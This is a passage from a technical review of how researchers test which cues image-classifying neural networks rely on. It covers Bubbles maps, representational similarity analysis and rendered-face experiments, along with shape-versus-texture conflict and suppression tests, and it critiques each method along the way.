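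Xu and colleagues used hundreds of holes, which should reduce the problem. A trained network's weights are fixed, so its strategy cannot change, but the visible fragments can still affect which cue decides the answer. For instance, the network in the drawn-head example usually followed the outline but could fall back on the hair. Bubbles would show that both cues are useful, but not which one dominates in a complete picture.

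The other problem is that a Bubbles map depends on the images as well as the observer. Murray and Gold analysed an observer who distinguishes two images, X and Y, by multiplying each pixel by a weight T and adding up the results with some noise. Apart from blurring by the holes, the expected map depends on the product T × (X − Y). If the two images are equally bright at some pixel, the map shows nothing there, however large the weight. Gosselin and Schyns suggested dividing by X − Y to recover the weights. Murray and Gold replied that this is impossible where the difference is zero and greatly magnifies noise where it is small. A Bubbles map shows which regions help an observer distinguish a particular set of images, but it can miss other regions that affect the observer's answers.

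### Which properties each layer separates

Bubbles relates the input to the answer but does not show what happens in the layers in between. To study those layers, Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares the pattern of similarities among a layer's activations with the pattern a given property would produce.

They took 10,000 random test images and recorded the activations aᵢ that each image i produced in a layer. The dissimilarity of two images is

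Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where r is the Pearson correlation. Two images with proportional patterns of activation, measured from their averages, have a dissimilarity of 0, and two with unrelated patterns have a dissimilarity of about 1. The researchers then built a second table, M, for each property. For ethnicity, M marks two images as alike if the faces have the same ethnicity and as different otherwise. The layer's score for ethnicity is r(D, M), the correlation between the entries of the two tables.

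Head angle and lighting angle along one axis scored highest in layers 1 to 4, ethnicity in layers 6 and 7, and identity in layer 10. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early layers learn various properties of the face implicitly, and that the later layers develop a representation of identity that stays stable when those properties change.

This order is plausible, but parts of it follow from the design. Layer 10 is the output layer and has one unit for each identity, so an accurate network must separate identities there. Ethnicity is also part of the label. Four identities share each random morphology and differ only in sex and ethnicity, so the network could not have reached 99% accuracy without telling those four apart.

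Head angle and lighting do not help determine the label, so their early peak is more informative, but it may not result from learning. Two faces under the same light have similar pixels, and even a network with random weights would preserve some of that similarity. Running the analysis on the untrained network would show how much.

The late peak for identity also depends partly on the statistic. Only about 1 in 2,000 pairs of images shows the same person, while half the pairs share an ethnicity. If the average dissimilarity of matching and non-matching pairs differed by three standard deviations for both properties, the score would be 0.83 for ethnicity and 0.07 for identity. A low identity score in layer 8 is therefore weak evidence that identity cannot yet be decoded there.

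### Shape and texture in the same face

The Glasgow model keeps a face's shape separate from its texture, which means the colours on its surface, including the eyebrows and lips as well as the skin. An experimenter can therefore alter one without altering the other, as Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) did in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, with the same kind of network and images.

For two of the 2,000 identities, the researchers added random noise to the numbers that define the person's shape while leaving the texture alone, then did the reverse. They made 10,000 versions of each kind. The network still identified every face with altered shape, but altering the texture caused a drop they reported as about 55%. They then made the shape noise five times as large as the variation that defines an identity. The resulting faces were grotesque, but the network still assigned 97% of them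 to the original person for one identity and 94% for the other. Earlier research they cite suggests the opposite pattern in people, who are more likely to see a different person when the shape changes.

With only two identities, the exact percentages may not be typical. In the first comparison, equal noise in the model's numbers may not remove equal amounts of useful information. The test with extreme shape noise avoids this problem, because such large distortions should have caused many errors if the network had relied heavily on shape.

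Xu and colleagues also looked for features that a layer represents but the decision does not use. They examined the layer just before the output and measured redundancy, the information about the stimulus S that the layer's activity L and the response R have in common:

Red(S; L; R) = I(S; L) + I(S; R) − I(S; R, L)

The last term is the information that activity and response together carry about the stimulus. If the two carry the same information, combining them adds nothing, and the redundancy equals the amount that each carries. The researchers calculated the redundancy for six principal components of the layer's activity, which covered 26% to 30% of its variation. These components carried information about many parts of the face, but only some of it overlapped with the information in the response. For one identity, the overlapping features included the shape of the jaw line, mouth and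 forehead and the colours around the mouth.

Redundancy is stronger evidence of use than a probe because it takes the response into account. But it still measures an association, so it cannot replace intervening on the layer's activity.

### Predicting people's ratings and using the same features

The Glasgow faces also allow a direct comparison with people. Daube and colleagues asked 14 staff members of a Glasgow institute to rate how closely random faces resembled four colleagues they all knew. On each of 1,800 trials per colleague, a participant saw six faces, chose the one most like the colleague and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. All the faces were shown from the front and matched the colleague's sex, age and ethnicity.

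The researchers trained five networks on renderings of the four colleagues and 2,000 random people. The networks had the same convolutional layers and differed mainly in what they had to learn. Two were autoencoders, which compress an image to a short list of numbers (here 512) and then produce an image from the list.

To predict a participant's ratings, Daube and colleagues took the activations Z that the rated faces produced in each network's most compressed layer and fitted a weighted sum to the ratings y. The weights were

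w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting. They tested the predictions on ratings that they had not used for fitting. They also made predictions from the true 3D shape, from the true texture and from 512 principal components of the raw pixels.

| Network | What it learned to do | Estimated probability that it predicts ratings better than true 3D shape |
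|---|---|---|
| Triplet | Place images of one person close together and images of different people far apart | 0% |
| Identity classifier | Name the person | 0% |
| Multiple classifier | Name the person, sex, ethnicity, age, expression, pose and lighting | 0% |
| Autoencoder | Reproduce the input image | 65% |
| View-invariant autoencoder | Produce a frontal view of the face from any pose | 75% |

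The autoencoders predicted the ratings about as well as the true shape did, while the true texture could not predict them. This fits the contrast in the previous experiment, since people judged resemblance by shape while a network that only had to name people relied mostly on texture.

The better a network predicted the ratings, the more information about the ratings it shared with the true shape. Adding the true shape to the autoencoders' activations did not improve the predictions, so the activations already contained the shape information that mattered for this task. In the results so far, networks with similar predictions also had similar features.

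The principal components of the raw pixels predicted the ratings almost as well as the autoencoders did, and the estimated probability that the ordinary autoencoder was better was only 86%. Two further tests distinguished them.

Daube and colleagues first used reverse correlation to reconstruct the face that each participant seemed to have in mind. For every point on the face, they fitted a line relating its position to the participant's ratings, then moved the point in the direction that went with higher ratings. They did the same with the ratings predicted from each network and from the pixels. The view-invariant autoencoder's reconstructions were closest to those based on the participants' ratings. All five networks had smaller errors than the pixel components, but only the autoencoders also correlated better with the human reconstructions.

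Another 12 people then identified the colleagues in frontal views and in faces turned 30° to either side, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. The view-invariant autoencoder matched their accuracy best in most conditions. The pixel components did badly when the face turned, although they were slightly better than either autoencoder on aged faces. The models therefore responded very differently to pose, which their almost equal success on frontal faces had not shown.

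Daube and colleagues fitted the regression weights to people's ratings, so the regression could use whichever activations helped predict those ratings. The results show that the shape information people use can be decoded from the autoencoders, but not that a network would rely on it to identify someone. The researchers also tried to obtain the ratings directly from the networks, without fitting weights, but failed.

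### Relevance maps and random starting weights

If two networks with equal accuracy could use different features, the same network might also learn different features when trained from different random starting weights. *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, by Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), is relevant to this question. They used real photographs and layer-wise relevance propagation, which makes a heat map by dividing the score for one label among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.

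The researchers compared 20 copies of VGG-16. Half had learned to classify objects in ImageNet and half to identify people in VGGFace, a collection of face photographs. They then trained each copy either to identify 101 people or to classify their gender, using 1,515 greyscale pictures that showed each person from 15 angles. Each combination of initial training and new task had five copies with different random starts. All the networks scored above 98%.

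To compare the maps, Crawford and colleagues masked the most relevant pixels, from a small share up to nearly all, and measured how fast accuracy fell. Masks from a network with a different random start reduced accuracy about as much as masks from the network itself, with no statistically significant difference for identity (p = 0.19) or gender (p = 0.77). Masks also transferred well between the identity and gender tasks. They transferred less well between networks with different earlier training, except for the ImageNet networks that classified gender. The VGGFace networks gave more weight to the eyes and nose, and the ImageNet networks to outer features such as the hair.

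Crawford and colleagues froze all the convolutional layers and gave random starting weights only to the final layer, so the five copies in each group had identical filters. Their relevance maps could differ only in how the final layer combined the filters' outputs, which makes the agreement across random starts less surprising. Complete retraining might give different maps. The reported tests also compare relevance maps with one another and not with random masks, so they don't measure how much better the chosen pixels are than an arbitrary selection.

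### Rendered faces and photographs

The main objection to the Glasgow experiments is that rendered faces vary less than photographs. The faces have no hair, and heads turn no more than 30°. The model ages everyone of a given sex and ethnicity in the same way. Apart from ageing, a person's texture is the same in every image, with no changes from tanning, make-up or a different camera.

The last point could explain why the network relied on texture. Pose and expression change a face's outline, but its colours remain a dependable cue to identity. Colours would be less dependable in photographs, so a network trained on photographs might rely more on shape. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the first study that they do not know whether their network could quickly learn to recognise people from ordinary photographs.

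There is a good reason to accept these limits of rendered faces. As Daube and colleagues argue, the features in natural images are correlated in unknown ways, so a researcher cannot tell which ones a network uses. When the rendered faces have no hair, hairstyle cannot explain a result about facial shape. But leaving out hair also removes a cue that networks may use on photographs, as the relevance maps of the ImageNet networks suggest.

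Networks trained on photographs also seem to handle rendered faces well. In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) asked 26 people to arrange 232 pairs of rendered faces by how different the faces in each pair looked. The faces came from the Basel face model, which was built from 200 face scans. They then tested how well distances between a network's activations predicted these judgements. VGG-16 trained on face photographs did at least as well as versions trained on Basel faces, so there was no sign that switching from photographs to renderings had harmed its predictions.

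This answers only part of the objection. It shows that rendered faces are realistic enough to test a network trained on photographs, but not that a network trained on rendered faces learns the same features as one trained on photographs. The test also didn't distinguish well between models. GIST, a simple summary of contrast at different orientations and scales, and a network trained on objects both predicted the judgements almost as well. Jozwik and colleagues used only frontal faces under one light, and they warn that this makes it harder to reject models based on simple image features.

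Results from other face networks are another reason not to generalise the reliance on texture. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) altered faces by changing the distances between features or by replacing the eyes or mouth with another person's. In both networks they tested, changing the distances altered the representation more than replacing features did, so both networks were sensitive to at least one aspect of facial geometry. However, a change in the representation need not change the identity that a network assigns to a face, and the two kinds of alteration may not have been equally large.

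The range of poses in training may also affect what a network learns. *Revisiting Marr in Face* (2024) reports that networks progress from a flat representation to one of visible surfaces and then to a 3D one, and that they must be trained on objects from diverse viewpoints to reach the last stage. A researcher could use the Glasgow model to test whether the range of poses also affects the cues a network uses, by training one network on a narrow range of head angles and another on a wide range, then testing both on faces with the same shape noise. If the second network made more errors, that would mean wider training had increased its reliance on shape.

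Generative networks trained on photographs produce more realistic faces, including hair. Daube and colleagues see promise in them but note that their internal settings are hard to understand and separate, so changing one may alter several properties of the face at once. Before using such a network for a controlled task, an experimenter would have to check that changing the hair doesn't also change the outline of the face.

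## Images in which shape and texture disagree

A photograph of a cat, unlike a Glasgow face, has no separate settings for shape and texture. To find out whether a network recognises the cat by its outline or its fur, researchers have to alter the finished picture, and most alterations change more than one property.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared two explanations of how networks recognise objects. The shape hypothesis, then the usual view, holds that a network combines edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and recognises a car from the way they fit together. The texture hypothesis holds that a network mostly matches local surface patterns such as fur, and that their arrangement matters little.

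BagNets, a family of networks whose receptive fields are too small to cover most whole objects, gave one reason to take the texture hypothesis seriously. A BagNet with a 33 × 33 pixel field had the right label among its top five predictions for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Small patches therefore predict the label well, but an ordinary network might still use something else. Geirhos and colleagues designed a conflict test to find out.

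### Making the conflict images

The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The elephant textures are close-ups of skin. Bottles have no such characteristic surface, so a "bottle texture" is a picture crowded with bottles. The researchers used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, because a network cannot follow a cue that it doesn't recognise.

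They combined the pictures by style transfer, a method for repainting one picture in the style of another. It passes both pictures through a trained convolutional network and takes the activations for the object picture as a record of its content. For the texture picture, it computes a table called a Gram matrix:

Gₖₗ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Fₖ(i, j) · Fₗ(i, j)

Here Fₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j. A large entry in the Gram matrix means that patterns k and l tend to occur in the same places, but summing over all positions discards where. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its activations resemble those of the object picture and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture picture. The result might be a cat with elephant skin.

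The researchers made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict. They sorted the networks' answers, which come from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, into the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". The score is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that fit the shape and nₜ the number that fit the texture. This is the preference score from the drawn-head example.

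### What people and networks answered

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Of the people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. The answers of deeper, wider and more compact networks also matched texture more often than shape, as did those of a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

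Geirhos and colleagues had also tested the networks on simpler pictures with little or no texture. The networks recognised black silhouettes much less well than people did, and did worse still on line drawings of edges. These results fit the texture hypothesis, but unfamiliarity alone could explain the errors, because the networks had not been trained on such pictures. Style transfer reduces this problem by keeping the pictures closer to photographs.

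In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut the textures to the shape of an object's silhouette and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these pictures. The researchers consider them harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated. But the weaker preference also suggests that part of the original preference came from the way style transfer spreads texture over the picture.

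### Training on repainted photographs

To test whether the preference for texture came from the architecture or the training data, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet. They gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434. Texture no longer predicts the label in these images, but the larger contours mostly remain.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
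|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel field | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel field | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

In these percentages, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the top five. The BagNets' low scores in the last column indicate that repainting removed most of the information in small patches. ResNet-50 could still learn the task, and its shape bias on the conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. So a convolutional network can learn to follow shape when texture stops being useful. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from the data rather than the network's design.

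The network was trained and tested on images repainted by style transfer, so it may partly have learned to ignore whatever style transfer adds. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for training and testing, which reduces this problem but may not remove it, since both methods lay a foreign pattern over an object's contours.

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that networks with a stronger shape bias coped better with distorted pictures, but their figures are mixed. On a standard set of 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, training on both versions of ImageNet lowered the average error score from 76.7 to 69.3. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81% but scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. The benefit of combined training may come from the greater variety of training pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite later work in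 which stylised training improved robustness independently of shape bias.

### Training methods, hidden layers and categories

Later researchers qualified the claim. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the training objective and augmentation, the random alteration of training images. According to Burgert and colleagues' summary, these two factors are the main source of the texture bias, and an augmentation such as blurring can increase shape bias more than changing the architecture.

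A network that answers "elephant" may still represent the cat's shape. Jiang and colleagues cite both Hermann, Chen and Kornblith and *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that shape can still be decoded from the hidden layers even when it does not determine the answer.

The third qualification concerns the categories. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, trained small networks to tell apart four kinds of animal at a time. They kept one animal and changed the other three:

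| Animal under test | First set of alternatives | Second set of alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | Cat, dog, lion (all hairy) | Hippopotamus, walrus, sea lion (smooth) | Weakening the pig's texture did more harm in the second set |
| Fox | Husky, wolf, golden retriever (similar shapes) | Rabbit, horse, bear (different shapes) | Weakening the fox's edges did more harm in the second set |
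| Lion | Bear, rabbit, monkey (different shapes) | Cheetah, tiger, cat (different textures) | Mild edge blurring did more harm than texture smoothing in the first set; texture mattered more in the second |

The network relied on whatever features distinguished the animal from the other classes. Training on labels should produce this behavior, so "biased towards texture" describes a network together with the task it was trained on.

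The evidence is rougher than it looks in the table. Dai and colleagues report 50 validation images for each task. If they divided these evenly, each animal had 12 or 13 images, and one extra mistake would lower its accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Strong edge blurring also created new edges around the blurred strip, and accuracy on the lions went back up.

Smoothing a pig's hair removes the cue for "pig", but when the other classes are hippopotamuses and sea lions, it also adds a cue for the wrong answer, because those animals typically have smooth skin. Part of the drop may therefore come from conflicting cues rather than a missing one. When the other classes are cats, dogs and lions, the same change doesn't make the pig look more like any of them.

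In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measured how useful each cue is in different sets of categories. They extracted separate shape, texture and colour images from photographs and trained one network on each type. On 12 ImageNet classes that they expected to differ mostly in shape, the shape network scored 90% and the texture network 84%, so texture was nearly sufficient even for these classes. On 14 classes chosen for texture, the texture network scored 81% and the shape network 64%. Since each network saw only one cue, these scores show how well each cue predicts the label, and a network that sees the whole photograph may use the cues in other proportions.

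### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues built and used the conflict images. The first is that the textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. In a picture crowded with bottles, for example, a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised a small bottle by its shape.

The second objection is that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. A convolutional network combines evidence from all positions, so this gives texture an advantage it lacks in a photograph, where fur covers only the cat. The weaker preference for texture on the cut-out silhouettes supports this objection.

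The third concerns the human participants, who answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects. Participants who were unsure may have looked for the icon that matched a contour in the picture. Burgert and colleagues used written labels instead, but their experiment was not a conflict test, so it doesn't show how much the icons contributed to the 95.9%.

Kim and colleagues raise a more basic problem, that people often cannot recognise the cues. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in the conflict images and in a new set of pictures. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

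In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers took this as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore. But people may also have chosen the shape because they could not tell what the texture was. They had recognised almost all the original texture pictures, so the difficulty must arise when style transfer applies a texture to another object. Style transfer defines texture by the activations of a convolutional network, and a pattern that preserves those activations need not preserve what people use to recognise a surface.

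The "shape" in these pictures is also narrower than the word suggests. Kim and colleagues compared many networks' accuracy at identifying it, class by class, with their accuracy on edge drawings and on silhouettes. Shape accuracy tracked accuracy on the edge drawings but largely did not track accuracy on the silhouettes. The conflict test therefore seems to measure whether a network relies more on local contours or on texture, and it seems to measure little about the network's use of the whole object's outline.

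The shape bias score depends on which answers the researchers allow. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from the full set of labels, the networks identified the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the choice was restricted to preselected categories, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. The same networks and images therefore gave a shape bias of 4 / 25 = 16% with the full set and 20 / 50 = 40% with the restricted set. The score excludes answers that matched neither shape nor texture, which made up about three-quarters of the answers with the full set.

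The ratio used to measure shape preference can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition. Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the weights in several ResNets from 32 bits to 2. On the conflict images, the preference for shape increased as the networks got worse. On Kim and colleagues' own pictures, the networks became worse at recognizing both shape and texture.

Those pictures show shape and texture separately, for 20 categories chosen because people recognise them easily by one or the other. The researchers score a network's sensitivity to a cue by the rank r of the correct label in its list of guesses:

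sensitivity = (1 / N) Σᵢ 1 / rᵢ

A correct first guess scores 1, a correct second guess ½, and a correct hundredth guess 0.01. ResNet-50's texture preference, calculated as its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of its texture and shape sensitivities, was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

The new score doesn't replace the old one, though, because the cues never compete within a picture. It measures how well the network recognises objects from each cue alone, whereas a conflict test measures which cue the network relies on when the two disagree. The result of 0.49 also depends on the categories, half of which Kim and colleagues chose for their distinctive shapes and half for their distinctive textures. The result does show that ResNet-50 can recognise suitable objects from shape without their usual texture.

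Despite these criticisms, some researchers still take the texture bias as established. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) treats it as a flaw and proposes a network that penalises texture features. The paper reports a texture bias of 55% for the ordinary ResNet-50, compared with the 78% that Geirhos and colleagues found. Because results differ this much between tests, a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which images and scoring rule produced it.

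### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with a suppression test. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so that it smooths surfaces but mostly stops at strong edges.
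- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the pictures, each seeing only one version of any photograph. As in the earlier experiment, each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by noise. Participants chose a category name from an alphabetical grid or clicked "not clear".

The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network, or the group of people, kept:

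| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
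| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when researchers removed much of the texture from the images, and nearly three-quarters when they disrupted local shape. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. The modern recipe uses longer training and alters the training pictures more heavily. Elaborate training isn't a reliable remedy, because EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, which are also convolutional, had it too and kept less than a quarter of their accuracy. The last two rows are vision transformers. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text, came closest to human performance.

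Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on five datasets from each of three fields: everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite pictures. Since the datasets have different numbers of classes, the researchers corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With ten classes, for example, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50%.

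On the photographs, disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most. Medical networks depended more on colour, which matters in pictures of skin and stained tissue, though the effect varied between datasets and could not occur in the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for aerial pictures depended most on texture and also lost accuracy without colour. Texture is a useful cue in these pictures because fields and residential areas are repeating patterns with no typical outline. As with the pigs and foxes, the cues a network uses depend on the categories it has to tell apart. They also depend on earlier training, since aerial networks that started from a network trained on ImageNet relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour.

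### Why preference and reliance can differ

A network can follow texture in a conflict test yet lose more accuracy when shape is removed than when texture is. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each label. In a photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 3 points to "cat", the fur contributes 2, and the best rival label has 2.5. Without the fur, "cat" still wins by 3 points to 2.5. Without the shape, "cat" has only 2 points and loses, so the network relies on shape in a suppression test, which removes one cue at a time.

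Style transfer now covers the whole frame with elephant skin. The texture fills twice the area that fur would, so it contributes 4 points to "elephant", while the cat's shape still contributes 3 to "cat". The network classifies the image as "elephant" and appears biased toward texture. The network is the same in both tests, but the conflict test compares the two cues at their strengths in the altered picture, while the suppression test compares the remaining cue with the rival labels.

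The two groups also categorize image features differently. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid breaks up anything wider than about 37 pixels, while a 3 × 3 grid leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide. Local shape, as Burgert and colleagues use the term, is therefore mostly structure that fits in the larger pieces but not the smaller ones, such as an animal's eye together with its ear. Geirhos and colleagues contrast local texture with global shape, and their definition of texture can include small shapes, such as individual bottles in a crowd of bottles.

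The results agree quite well on global shape. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so the overall arrangement of the object was not essential. Tests with outlines alone measure the role of global shape more directly.

The BagNets classify ImageNet well with 33-pixel receptive fields, which are slightly smaller than the pieces of the 6 × 6 grid. ResNet-50 could therefore in principle have learned to classify images from patches of that size alone. But it failed on most of the shuffled pictures, so it had evidently learned to depend on larger structures as well, unless the shuffling did some other damage.

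### What the alterations removed and added

One reason to doubt the size of the difference that Burgert and colleagues measured is that they chose most of the 800 photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Such pictures probably have strong, redundant cues, which would make any network look robust when one cue is removed.

In a partial check using all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. The 38% loss from reducing texture is almost twice the 20% loss in the main experiment. Some of that increase may arise because telling apart 1,000 classes requires finer distinctions than telling apart 16. Local shape still mattered more than texture, both on average and for 88% of the classes. The exceptions include zebras, corn and stone walls.

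The scoring rule had a smaller effect. In the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. When they took the most probable category as the answer, ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy under local shape disruption instead of 28%, and 84% under texture reduction instead of 80%.

A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. To check what each one did, Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the amount of fine variation in an image, and shape by how closely its edges matched those of the original. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape score. ResNet-50's accuracy may have held up under the filter because about half the texture remained. The researchers acknowledge that neither alteration removes its target completely.

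The shape score is a doubtful measure, though. Jiang and colleagues showed that moving a picture five pixels to the side substantially reduces such scores, even though the object's shape is unchanged. The 18% may therefore understate how much recognisable shape survived the shuffle, and the 52% and the 18% should not be compared on a common scale.

Shuffling also adds something, namely straight edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested these edges separately by copying the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the original. Relative accuracy was as follows:

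| Network | 4 × 4 lines only | 4 × 4 shuffle | 8 × 8 lines only | 8 × 8 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Burgert and colleagues point out that shuffling does more harm than the lines alone, so the lines cannot explain the whole effect. But they might explain much of it, since with the 8 × 8 grid the first network lost 93 points to shuffling and 46 to the lines alone. Some of the loss from the lines may itself come from disrupted shape, because lines drawn over an object interrupt its contours. The main experiment, which used a 6 × 6 grid, had no control for the lines.

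The figures help to interpret the improvement from modern training. Burgert and colleagues warn that some training methods, such as blanking out or pasting in rectangular patches, resemble shuffling. A network trained this way might cope better simply because it has seen artificial edges before. But with the 8 × 8 grid, both versions of ResNet-50 lost about the same amount to the lines alone, and the modern version still did much better on the shuffled pictures, so its advantage there must have another source, perhaps a greater ability to recognise an object from separate parts.

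### Comparing equal amounts of damage

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues tried to put the two kinds of alteration on one scale by measuring how much harder each made it to tell the categories apart, rather than how much texture or shape it removed.

They described each picture by the strength of local patterns at several scales in 21 regions, using fixed formulas instead of a trained network. From the unaltered pictures, they then calculated the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories. In that space, S_B measures how far apart the categories' averages are, and S_W how widely the pictures of each category scatter around their average. The ratio J = S_B / S_W is high when the categories form tight, distant clusters. The damage done by an alteration is

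SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. A value of 0 means that the categories are as separable as before, and a value of 0.5 means that the ratio has halved.

Jiang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur, which smooths the whole image, including edges, and grid distortion, which stretches and bends it. They varied the strength of both and compared the networks' accuracy at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. The researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

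The reversal has more than one possible cause, because Jiang and colleagues changed both the alterations and the comparison. Blur is harsher than the bilateral filter and damages contours along with texture. Bending is gentler than shuffling in that it adds no straight edges and keeps neighbouring parts together. Even at a single representative setting, without matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. EfficientNet kept 75% and 73%, so the order varied between networks.

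The index may also bias the comparison towards this result. Jiang and colleagues calculated the separating directions and the original value of J from the same 800 pictures, using up to 512 combined measurements for each. With so many measurements, the directions can fit accidental details of individual pictures, and an alteration that disturbs those details lowers J even if the categories remain easy to recognise. Bending is likely to do this because it moves parts of an object from one of the 21 regions to another. If the index overstates the damage from bending, a distortion does less harm than a blur with the same score, and the networks would keep more accuracy under the distortion whichever cue they relied on.

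Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, but these would have the same weakness if they rely on the same measurements. The researchers limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and measurements they used.

Two further experiments would help explain the disagreement. The first would score the bilateral filter and the shuffled grids on the same index as blur and bending, to show whether the reversal comes from the matching or from the new alterations. The second would calculate the separating directions from one set of photographs and measure the damage on another, so that accidental details would no longer count as information about the category.

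## Which cue a network learns when several would do

If every triangle in a training set is red and every square is blue, a network could learn to classify them by shape, colour or a mixture of both, and more images of the same kind would not settle which. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Which network it returns then depends on the architecture, the starting weights and how training adjusts those weights. Experimenters therefore sometimes build in redundant cues on purpose, to see which one a given network comes to use under a given training procedure.

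A model with two weights shows how training can determine which cue a network relies on. Suppose colour gives a signal of size 2 and shape a signal of size 1, both positive for triangles and negative for squares. The output for a triangle is 2w₁ + w₂, and the target is 1. The weights (0.5, 0) fit perfectly using only colour, and (0, 1) fit perfectly using only shape. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so from (0, 0) it moves in the direction (2, 1) and stops at (0.4, 0.2). Colour then supplies 0.8 of the output and shape 0.2. If a triangle is blue, the squares' colour, the output is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the model classifies it as a square.

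The model can learn a different rule if its weights start at different values. When they start at (−0.5, 1), the output is again 0 before training, but the weights end at (−0.1, 1.2) and the model classifies a blue triangle as a triangle. Both models fit the training data perfectly.

### What is decodable before and after training

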